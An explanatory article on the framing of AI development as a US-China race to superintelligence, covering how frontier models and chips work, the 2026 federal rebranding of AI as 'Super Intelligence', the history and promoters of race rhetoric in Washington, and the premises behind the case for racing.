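# Superintelligence as a National Race: American Industrial Policy and the Critics of Scale

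## The contestants, the technology and the terms

The race to superintelligence, or the race frame, describes artificial intelligence (AI) development as a contest between nations, chiefly the United States and China, in which one side wins and the others lose. The prize is AI far more capable than people. American politicians and technology executives often use this frame. President Donald Trump wrote of a race for global dominance in AI in *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order that set up a federal programme of AI for science. American officials have invoked the race to justify public support for data centres and limits on advanced chip sales to China, and to resist regulation at home. Some critics doubt that the nations are racing at all, or that such a race could have a winner. Others accept the rivalry but think the United States has relied too heavily on a scale-first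 strategy, which prioritises more chips, data centres and energy over other routes to capability or advantage.

### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Nearly all of today's are large language models, programs that take in text (and often images or sound) and produce new text one fragment at a time. Each contains a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Engineers call these numbers parameters, or weights, and do not write them by hand.

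Training sets the network's parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the network a passage and has it predict the next fragment of a word. Software then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. After trillions of fragments from websites, books and computer code, the network has a broad command of language and a great deal of factual knowledge. A second stage, post-training, makes the network useful. Developers show it examples of good answers. They also set it problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as programming tasks, and adjust the parameters to favour whatever led to a correct result. This last method, called reinforcement learning, has made up a growing share of the work since 2024.

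Training and running AI takes computing power, or compute. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of word fragments in the training text. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A high-end chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so one chip would need some 475 years. Ten thousand chips would finish in about 17 days. Frontier developers now work on a much larger scale, but their compute still depends on the number of chips, their quality, and how long they run. Answering users' questions also takes compute, so a developer short of chips has to choose between serving customers and training the next model.

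Very few firms can supply the chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, though Google designs its own. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. This narrow supply chain makes it feasible for a government to restrict a rival's access. The chips then go into data centres, the largest of which draw a gigawatt or more, about the output of a big nuclear reactor. A developer with money and chips may still wait years for a connection to the electricity grid.

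Researchers determine how much this equipment achieves. Better training methods let a developer reach a given level of ability with less compute. These methods are harder to keep inside a country than hardware, because researchers publish papers and change employers.

A trained model's parameters, called weights, are stored in a computer file. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Other developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The publisher can't recall downloaded copies, and a government can't remove them by blocking the publisher's website. Many of these models are not fully open, because their publishers withhold the training data and code. The largest also need expensive machines to run.

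### AGI, superintelligence and industrial policy

People use the terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" loosely. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports a similar definition from the AI entrepreneur Guy Zidkia, who described superintelligence as intelligence that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. The difference matters in a contest between states because AGI would be something like an enormous supply of competent staff, while superintelligence could in principle produce weapons or discoveries beyond the reach of any human team.

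Neither term has an agreed test. Frontier models in December 2026 outperform leading specialists at some kinds of mathematics and programming but are less dependable elsewhere, so two people who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Superintelligence is easier to judge, because no company has shown a system that beats the best people at nearly everything. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon.

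Industrial policy is an older term from economics. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (2023), by Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik, defines it as government policy that explicitly aims to change the structure of economic activity in pursuit of some public goal. A subsidy for chip factories qualifies, and so might a tariff, a promise to buy the chips, or permission to build on federal land. A general cut in company tax does not qualify, because it isn't meant to steer what the economy produces.

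### "Super Intelligence", the federal name for AI

In Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump told federal departments and agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), official letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy papers must use the new terms as far as the law permits, but existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old ones. The firm expects friction as federal wording diverges from that of state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes.

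Trump had tried out the name "super intelligence" a week earlier at the United Nations, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first took 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The order mentions no other consultation, and the name did not come from any finding that AI had crossed a threshold. Trump called it "a much more accurate term" on 4 December, Giella reports, and has labelled people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy.

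The order defines SI as whatever federal law already defines as AI. That definition, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. It sets no minimum level of ability, and on a natural reading it includes a film recommendation service and a bank's credit-scoring program.

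A narrower definition may follow. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft one for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the current statutory definition. Wiley Rein's lawyers expected the draft to build on Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September. In that speech he stressed growth and national competitiveness and opposed new international structures that might constrain innovation. No draft appears to have become public by the 28 November deadline or in the week after, since Giella was still giving the old statutory text as the official meaning of SI on 6 December. Kratsios may have delivered a draft privately.

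Agencies have applied the name unevenly. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that a department cable extended it to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records. Yet the department's page on Pax Silica, its project to secure the AI supply chain, opens with "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times, by Giella's count.

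The more serious problem is that the term has two meanings. The Department of Energy announced research awards under the Genesis Mission to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". A reader who knows the word in its technical sense would conclude that the US government is paying for minds beyond human ability, or already has them. One of the funded projects is MAESTRO (Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization), which, judging by its name, is software for working out what lies underground. Half of the 12 projects have "AI" in their names. Superintelligence already exists under the federal name, which covers any AI, but not in the technical sense. An official can therefore proclaim American leadership in Super Intelligence without claiming anything about superintelligence, and many listeners will not notice the difference.

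The confusion can also work against the technology's supporters. Six days before the order, ABC News's *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) covered a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence. In the new federal vocabulary, this sounds like a ban on all AI, including film recommendation systems.

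Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that Trump was taking over an existing technical term, and some of the experts covered by Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, consider the name more aspirational than accurate. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier models that have reached superintelligence or come close, which would at least preserve the distinction between superintelligence and other AI. Until Congress settles the matter, readers have to rely on spelling to tell the two meanings apart. The industry writes "superintelligence" as one lowercase word, while the federal name is two capitalized words.

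### The companies

Private companies, not governments, build the American frontier models. On the day Trump signed the renaming order, technology executives signed a separate accord, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Stanciuc lists six signatures, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and these are a fair list of the main American competitors. The strongest models available to the public are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Meta, with Muse, and xAI, with Grok, are trying to catch up. xAI is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Nvidia sells chips to most of the field. Microsoft and Amazon matter mainly because they own data centres and invest in other companies, Microsoft in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic.

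These companies compete with one another at least as hard as they compete with China. Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly out of fear that Google would get too far ahead. Staff who disagreed with OpenAI's direction left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, by then estranged from OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. China had little to do with any of this, and the companies would be competing for customers, researchers and chips even if China had no AI industry. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it and rents it computing power. If one of these companies slowed down, the first rival to benefit might be another American company, even when its executives warn that the winner would be China.

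China's developers are mostly private companies too. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, is the best known abroad. It drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a reasoning model that anyone could download. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, publishes the Qwen models, and the start-ups Moonshot AI and Zhipu publish Kimi and GLM. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the popular chatbot Doubao. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, although they trail the best closed American models by some months.

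Publishing a model's weights makes commercial sense for a company short of chips, because users can run the model on their own machines. But it is not a fixed national policy, and ByteDance and Alibaba have both kept some of their strongest models closed. Chinese developers also compete fiercely with one another on price, and their 2024 price war had nothing to do with Washington. But all of them have limited access to Nvidia's best chips. Huawei, the telecommunications company, makes the main domestic alternative.

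### The governments

Washington's influence comes from its power to permit, forbid and buy. The Department of Commerce licenses chip exports, federal agencies control land and permits, and the armed forces are a large customer. The government also owns computers. The Genesis Mission order directs the Secretary of Energy to provide researchers with high-performance computing, including the national laboratories' supercomputers.

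In October 2026 Trump added a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so its influence depends on its members' other jobs and on the president's attention. The White House also does not speak for all of American government. Newsom's refusal of the new name is a small example, but California is also home to most of the leading companies and passes its own AI laws.

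The Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, set national goals for AI. In 2017 the council published a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Local governments help to pay for data centres, and regulators vet chatbots before the public can use them. This gives Beijing more ways to influence its companies than Washington has to influence American ones, but it does not mean that Beijing is using that influence to reach superintelligence first.

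Other powers matter to the contest but do not lead it. The European Union has the broadest AI law, one developer of international standing in France's Mistral, and, in ASML, a company that every maker of advanced chips depends on. The United Kingdom has the headquarters of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, and a government institute that tests frontier models for dangers. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia offer capital, energy and sites for data centres, but they need American permission to get the chips to fill them. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but his country has since fallen well behind. Sanctions have cut it off from advanced chips, and many of its engineers are abroad.

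## How superintelligence became a national race in Washington

When American officials began to describe AI as a contest with China, around 2017, they wanted to stay ahead in an important industry and keep a military edge, not to build superintelligence. Under President Joe Biden, some officials came to see AGI as the prize in that contest. In 2025, Trump's advisers made worldwide use of American technology the goal instead. By 2026, the administration was again describing the contest with China as one that would decide everything.

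### China's plan and an American commission

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat China's best player of the board game Go. Chinese commentators called the defeat a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, according to *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report to Congress. Two months later China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. An American lead in AI had therefore alarmed China well before the United States had a Sputnik moment of its own.

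The plan alarmed Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation of technology lobbying, dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Few of the early warnings concerned human-level AI. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2019 Mark Esper, the defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military.

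According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that his claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Congress gave the contest official standing in 2018, when it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In the commission's 2021 *Final Report*, the executive director described the mission from Congress as maintaining the American advantage in AI. The commissioners could therefore take the contest as given and consider only how to stay ahead. They asked for more research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial developers, and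 tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Jason Matheny, who was involved in the commission, later joined the Biden White House and helped prepare its controls on chip exports.

### The Biden team and the turn to AGI

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wanted the United States to stay several generations ahead of China in semiconductors and AI. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) calls this the Sullivan doctrine. It accompanied a "small yard, high fence" policy of strong protection for a few critical technologies. The administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

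ChatGPT changed what some officials thought was at stake. Transformer describes three ideas that spread through policy circles after its release: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A country that falls behind in an ordinary industry can catch up later, as South Korea did in memory chips, but if these ideas are right, a country that falls behind on AGI cannot. Chip controls, which had begun as a way to keep a lead, could now look like a way to decide the whole contest.

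The best-known evidence of how Biden's officials talked in private is Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column that two of the outlet's founders wrote from a call with Sullivan three days before he left office. It reports that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China, whatever the officials said in public about misinformation or lost jobs. The column sums up their view this way: "Nothing else matters, they basically said." That line is the journalists' paraphrase and isn't attributed to a named official, and later accounts, including Transformer's, have dropped the word "basically". The column is decent evidence of the officials' mood, but not of how they reached any particular decision.

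Sullivan wanted to beat China, but he also thought AI could go badly wrong whoever was ahead. At a White House briefing that same month, a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat to national security. He named the speed of AI's development rather than the easy answers, China and Russia (Washington Examiner, *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*, 2025). He told Axios that Trump should try to work with China's leader, Xi Jinping, on a global framework for AI. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

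### The call for a Manhattan Project

The race to AGI became a formal proposal on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made its first recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give the necessary goods a DX rating, the highest priority in the defence supply system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. All 12 commissioners, appointed by leaders of both parties, voted for the report, but they voted on its 32 recommendations together.

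The recommendation surprised specialists. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, from the policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, described the commission as well respected in Washington and joked that every AI policy researcher's phone lit up at once.

The commission defined AGI inconsistently, as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part describes AGI and the second describes something closer to superintelligence, so Congress could not have told from the text which one it was being asked to fund.

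The commission offered much evidence that China wanted to lead in AI, but very little that it was racing to AGI. The commissioners found the United States ahead on most of the ingredients of AI and described China's record as one of "mixed success". Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Three American companies held 67% of the world cloud market, against roughly 8% for the three largest Chinese providers. Alibaba's chairman had said that Chinese AI firms trailed American ones by at least two years. Some trends favoured China, however. Its share of the world's elite AI researchers, by place of work, rose from under 3% in 2019 to 12% in 2022, while the American share fell from 65% to 57%. This evidence is a reasonable basis for taking China seriously as a competitor, but it does not establish that China has a crash programme to build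 AGI.

One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, went further than the commission's report, saying that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong 2024, for Reuters). Helberg was then an adviser to the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race*, searched the report's 793 pages for support for this claim and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it.

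The missing evidence might be secret, since the commission receives classified briefings and puts some of what it learns in a classified annex. But in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, said he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China had pulled ahead. He also said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. So he based his case on the consequences of a mistake and gave little weight to any known Chinese project.

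That is a reasonable argument for watching China closely and preparing. It is a weaker argument for a crash programme, because no discovery about China could count against it. Even if intelligence agencies found no Chinese AGI project, by this reasoning the United States should still race in case they had missed one. Lovely compared the proposal to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

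Lovely's essay drew objections too. One reader pointed out that a Chinese plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Beijing privately wanted in 2024. The reader also thought it petty to dwell on technical slips, such as the commission's references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3", if the commissioners were right that AGI would matter enormously. Both points are fair, but the same reader doubted that China was racing yet and feared that American calls for a race would prompt it to start.

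The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has since broadened its concerns. Its *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the definition of AGI but concentrates on Chinese open-weight models and the data that Chinese factories generate by using them. It warns that even if controls on computing power for training succeed, China might still gain an advantage through these models and data.

### Sputnik, and a race for customers

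DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office. The next day Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and the phrase spread through speeches and news reports. On 27 January Trump told House Republicans that the model should be a wake-up call for American industry.

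Sputnik is an imperfect precedent for DeepSeek's R1. In 1957 the Soviet Union did something no American had done, whereas R1 closely and cheaply followed a kind of model that OpenAI had introduced months earlier. A better Cold War parallel might be the Soviet atomic test of 1949, when a rival caught up sooner than Washington expected. The choice of precedent affects policy. Americans remember that Sputnik led to NASA and the moon landing, so that comparison suggests a bigger national effort is the remedy, while the 1949 test suggests that a lead may not last however large the effort.

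People also appealed to the race when drawing opposite lessons from R1 about whether the government should do less or more. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which he thought had hobbled American companies. Randall Schriver, the vice chair of the China commission, found the timing of R1 "really quite helpful" to an administration considering tighter export controls.

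"America is the country that started the AI race," Trump said in July 2025 at a Washington event called "Winning the AI Race", and he promised that America would win it. His administration published its AI Action Plan the same day, with global dominance as the aim. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* objected that nobody had named a finish line. Anyone could check whether a country had built a bomb before Hitler or put a man on the moon, it argued, but AI developers could not even agree on what "smart" meant.

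Trump's advisers defined winning in terms of market share, a less dramatic goal than AGI. For Sacks, it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", the combination of chips, models and applications that customers use. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, who had dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction, gave much the same definition in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). One advantage of this goal is that market share is measurable. The goal also changes which policies make sense, because selling American chips abroad helps the United States win customers but would set it back in a race to AGI.

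The older meanings survived alongside this one. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, spoke at the same Axios conference as Krishnan and said that the values of whichever nation won would dominate AI. Cruz wanted Congress to put beating China ahead of regulating AI safety. He and Krishnan described winning differently, and a country could achieve either kind of win without the other.

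### The stakes in 2026

The administration's language became starker in 2026. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who took a leading role in AI policy and in economic relations with China, told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A Chinese report of the same speech, Guancha's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), includes his claim that Beijing was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead. On this view, even people who want an agreement with China have a reason to want an American lead.

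In September Bessent went further, saying at an event that if China were to pull away in AI "then nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). His wording is almost the same as the private view that Axios attributed to Biden's team. Trump put it more briefly that month: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

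Neither man said that the prize was superintelligence in the technical sense. Official wording has not made the meaning clearer since the renaming order, which came two weeks after Trump's slogan appeared in the press. In November, for example, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi would advance a dialogue on SI, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The planned topics included testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command, which are as relevant to existing AI as to superintelligence. Officials nonetheless now speak of stakes as high as those of a contest for superintelligence.

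Bessent's remarks also show that the administration can hold talks with a rival while racing against it. He expected the two governments to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Trump had agreed to the channel in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Support for the race has come from both parties. Axios' June 2025 *Behind the Curtain* column called the fear of Chinese supremacy in AI a rare belief Trump and Biden shared. But the agreement has limits. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, argued that neither country could safely race ahead without talking to the other about the dangers. Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill would ban superintelligence, invited two Chinese scientists to a panel at the Capitol, and conservatives accused him of cosying up to Beijing. On the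 right, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon has attacked rapid AI development as a threat to Trump voters' jobs. These dissenters disagree about most other things, and they have not changed the administration's position.

### Who promoted the race, and why

Many of the people who warned of a race stood to gain from one. In *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace how the technology industry used the idea of a race to pursue export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. One of the four drew on that work for the Transformer investigation, which compares what executives and investors said in advertisements, testimony and policy submissions with their contracts, donations, investments and links to officials.

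Military suppliers are the clearest examples. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and Scale AI received a $249 million defence deal in 2022. Palantir's chief executive spoke of a choice between owning AI and letting China and Russia own it, and the company won contracts worth up to $10 billion. OpenAI's submission to the government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a widely read 2024 essay on beating China to AGI, later started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes arms-race rhetoric as a critical asset that brings government patronage to the American industry as a whole.

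A different group worried mainly about catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global dangers, funded the think tanks RAND and CSET and a programme that placed AI specialists in government offices. People from these circles helped to persuade Biden's officials that AGI might be near and that chips were the way to slow China. They were not selling anything to the Pentagon, although the foundation had close links with Anthropic and had once given OpenAI $30 million. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, so Transformer was partly investigating its own funder.

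Companies with different interests cite the race in support of opposing policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the danger that China will build powerful AI first as a reason to restrict chip sales. Nvidia has said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to supply them. Commercial interest therefore explains each company's preferred policy fairly well, but it explains less well why so many people with opposed interests believe there is a race.

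The documents show who benefited and who had access to officials, but rarely that a company changed an official's mind. The closest example is Sullivan's account of a talk with Andreessen, who told him that a national security adviser should consider the benefits of the world's AI applications "running on American rails" as well as the technology's risks. Sullivan called this "a very fair point". In March 2025 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the winner would build "the AI rails for the world", and Trump's advisers soon defined victory the same way. An investor's argument had reached a Democratic White House before a Republican one adopted it as policy, although several of Trump's advisers were investors themselves and had little need to learn it from Sullivan.

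In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the United States and China are not racing towards a decisive strategic advantage, though he does not deny that they are rivals. He warns that such a race could begin if each government came to believe the other was already pursuing that advantage. Transformer supports this with a remark from a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, where a Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's comment, but it describes a plausible way for the race narrative to cause harm.

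But people with a stake in an argument can still be right. Transformer accepts that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns, and the record supports this. Congress asked its commission to preserve an American lead before OpenAI had a product to sell. Biden's officials imposed chip controls that cost Nvidia, one of the country's most valuable companies, a large part of its Chinese business. Sullivan and Kuiken argued for staying ahead while admitting that the technology was dangerous, which someone merely trying to sell it would be unlikely to volunteer.

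Even if they are sincere, they can be wrong. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, quite possibly in good faith, but the Soviet lead in missiles didn't exist. This history is a good reason to check claims about China from people with something to sell, particularly claims about secret programmes. It doesn't show whether being first to superintelligence would be worth racing for, since that depends on what the winner would gain.

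## The argument for racing and what winning would mean

Two documents set out the case for racing more fully than any politician has. *The Free World Must Prevail* is a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, describes two futures. In one the United States has protected its lead in computing power, and in the other China has almost caught up. Aschenbrenner writes about superintelligence and war. Anthropic writes about "transformative AI", which it expects by 2028 and compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre, and it worries more about repression, hacking and who sets the rules. Neither document numbers its premises, but between them they supply six:

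1. Developers can build superintelligence soon.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a decisive and lasting advantage.
3. A rival will build it if the United States does not.
4. An American win is much better than a rival's.
5. Public policy can decide who is first.
6. The dangers of racing are smaller than those of losing.

If all six are true, the United States should race.

Aschenbrenner put AGI at around 2027. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out that Anthropic's date has moved. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027. Aschenbrenner recommends assuming that China will make an all-out effort once Beijing grasps the stakes, much as the China commission's Michael Kuiken did. Both documents argue that chip controls and better protection of models against theft and copying can preserve the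 American lead, and that a comfortable lead would make the technology safer. Aschenbrenner writes that a leader two years ahead could pause for six months to check that it can control its systems, while a leader two months ahead would have no margin.

The argument can withstand considerable doubt about premises 1 and 3, but it needs the other four. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and a government could prepare for a rival's superintelligence on a modest chance of one if losing would be terrible enough. But if the first builder gains little, or keeps its gains only briefly, coming second is tolerable. If who wins makes little difference, nobody should accept much risk to be first. If policy cannot change who wins, the money is wasted, and if racing is more dangerous than losing, the United States should not race even if it would win. Premises 2 and 4 matter most, because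 they determine how much is at stake.

### Four meanings of winning

Premise 2 is about decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that advocates of racing usually use other terms. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner of a decisive economic and military advantage.

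"Winning" can also mean something much smaller, such as being first to a particular capability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. But winning in this sense leaves open how long the advantage will last.

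Anthropic estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and thought that better policy could extend this lead to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. China would then have to wait until 2029 or 2030 to match what American developers released in 2028. A country could hold such a lead for decades without defeating its rival, which would keep matching its models a year or two later.

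Winning can also mean market dominance, the definition that Trump's advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan preferred. The AI Action Plan, which the consultancy American Global Strategies quotes in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economically and militarily. Having the best model doesn't guarantee market dominance. In Anthropic's bad scenario, Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries by running cheaper Chinese models that are merely good enough.

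None of these three amounts to the power to dominate a rival, yet arguments for decisive advantage often cite evidence for one of them. Anthropic is more careful than most, warning that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It expects a continuing contest over model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a reply to a later essay by Amodei, still finds the important questions unanswered, namely which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics should stop mattering once one country has a slightly better model.

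### How a lead could become power

When CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, introduced its study *Superpowers and AGI* in September, it complained that much less work has gone into what AGI would do for a country than into whether anyone can build it. The study offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI arrives. The case for racing treats AGI as pure gain for whoever has it, which makes the possibility of losing influence easy to overlook. Advocates of racing describe several ways to turn a lead into power, some much faster than others.

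Automated research comes first because it would contribute to all the others. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, fitting a century of military invention into less than a decade. Anthropic describes how automated research could widen a lead. More compute lets a developer run more experiments, which yield better training methods, and the resulting models then help build their successors.

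In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon objects that inventions are not yet capabilities. Even if AGI had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, he writes, someone would still have to build factories, settle thousands of small design decisions among people with conflicting interests, and teach an army to use the result. He therefore suspects that the country that best reorganised its defence industry would gain the most militarily, which depends more on its politics than on its AI models.

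Cyber operations go from idea to use fastest because software needs no factory. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligent systems might shut down older militaries by hacking alone. Anthropic expects a government to deploy a new cyber or targeting capability within weeks. But in its own best example, AI also helped defenders. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Fearon adds that when both sides can penetrate each other's systems, neither can be sure its own equipment will work, which might make commanders slightly less willing to start a war. He concedes that a side with far better hacking and defences could gain a great deal on the battlefield, at least for a while.

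Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a lead in military technology can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. The war is convincing evidence that a few decades of ordinary progress can be decisive. It is weaker evidence about China or Russia, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to threaten its attackers with.

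Economic growth is the slowest route. Aschenbrenner considers annual growth in the tens of percent plausible once robots can do most labour, and Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that the extra output would pay for a larger and more automated military. But a rival could see this happening and would have years to copy it, build up its own forces or interfere. Economists can at least model whether a head start in growth becomes permanent. A RAND report offers a framework for telling when economic feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting constraint on a rival, and it warns against both overreacting to temporary leads and missing lasting ones.

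### A six-month lead, worked through

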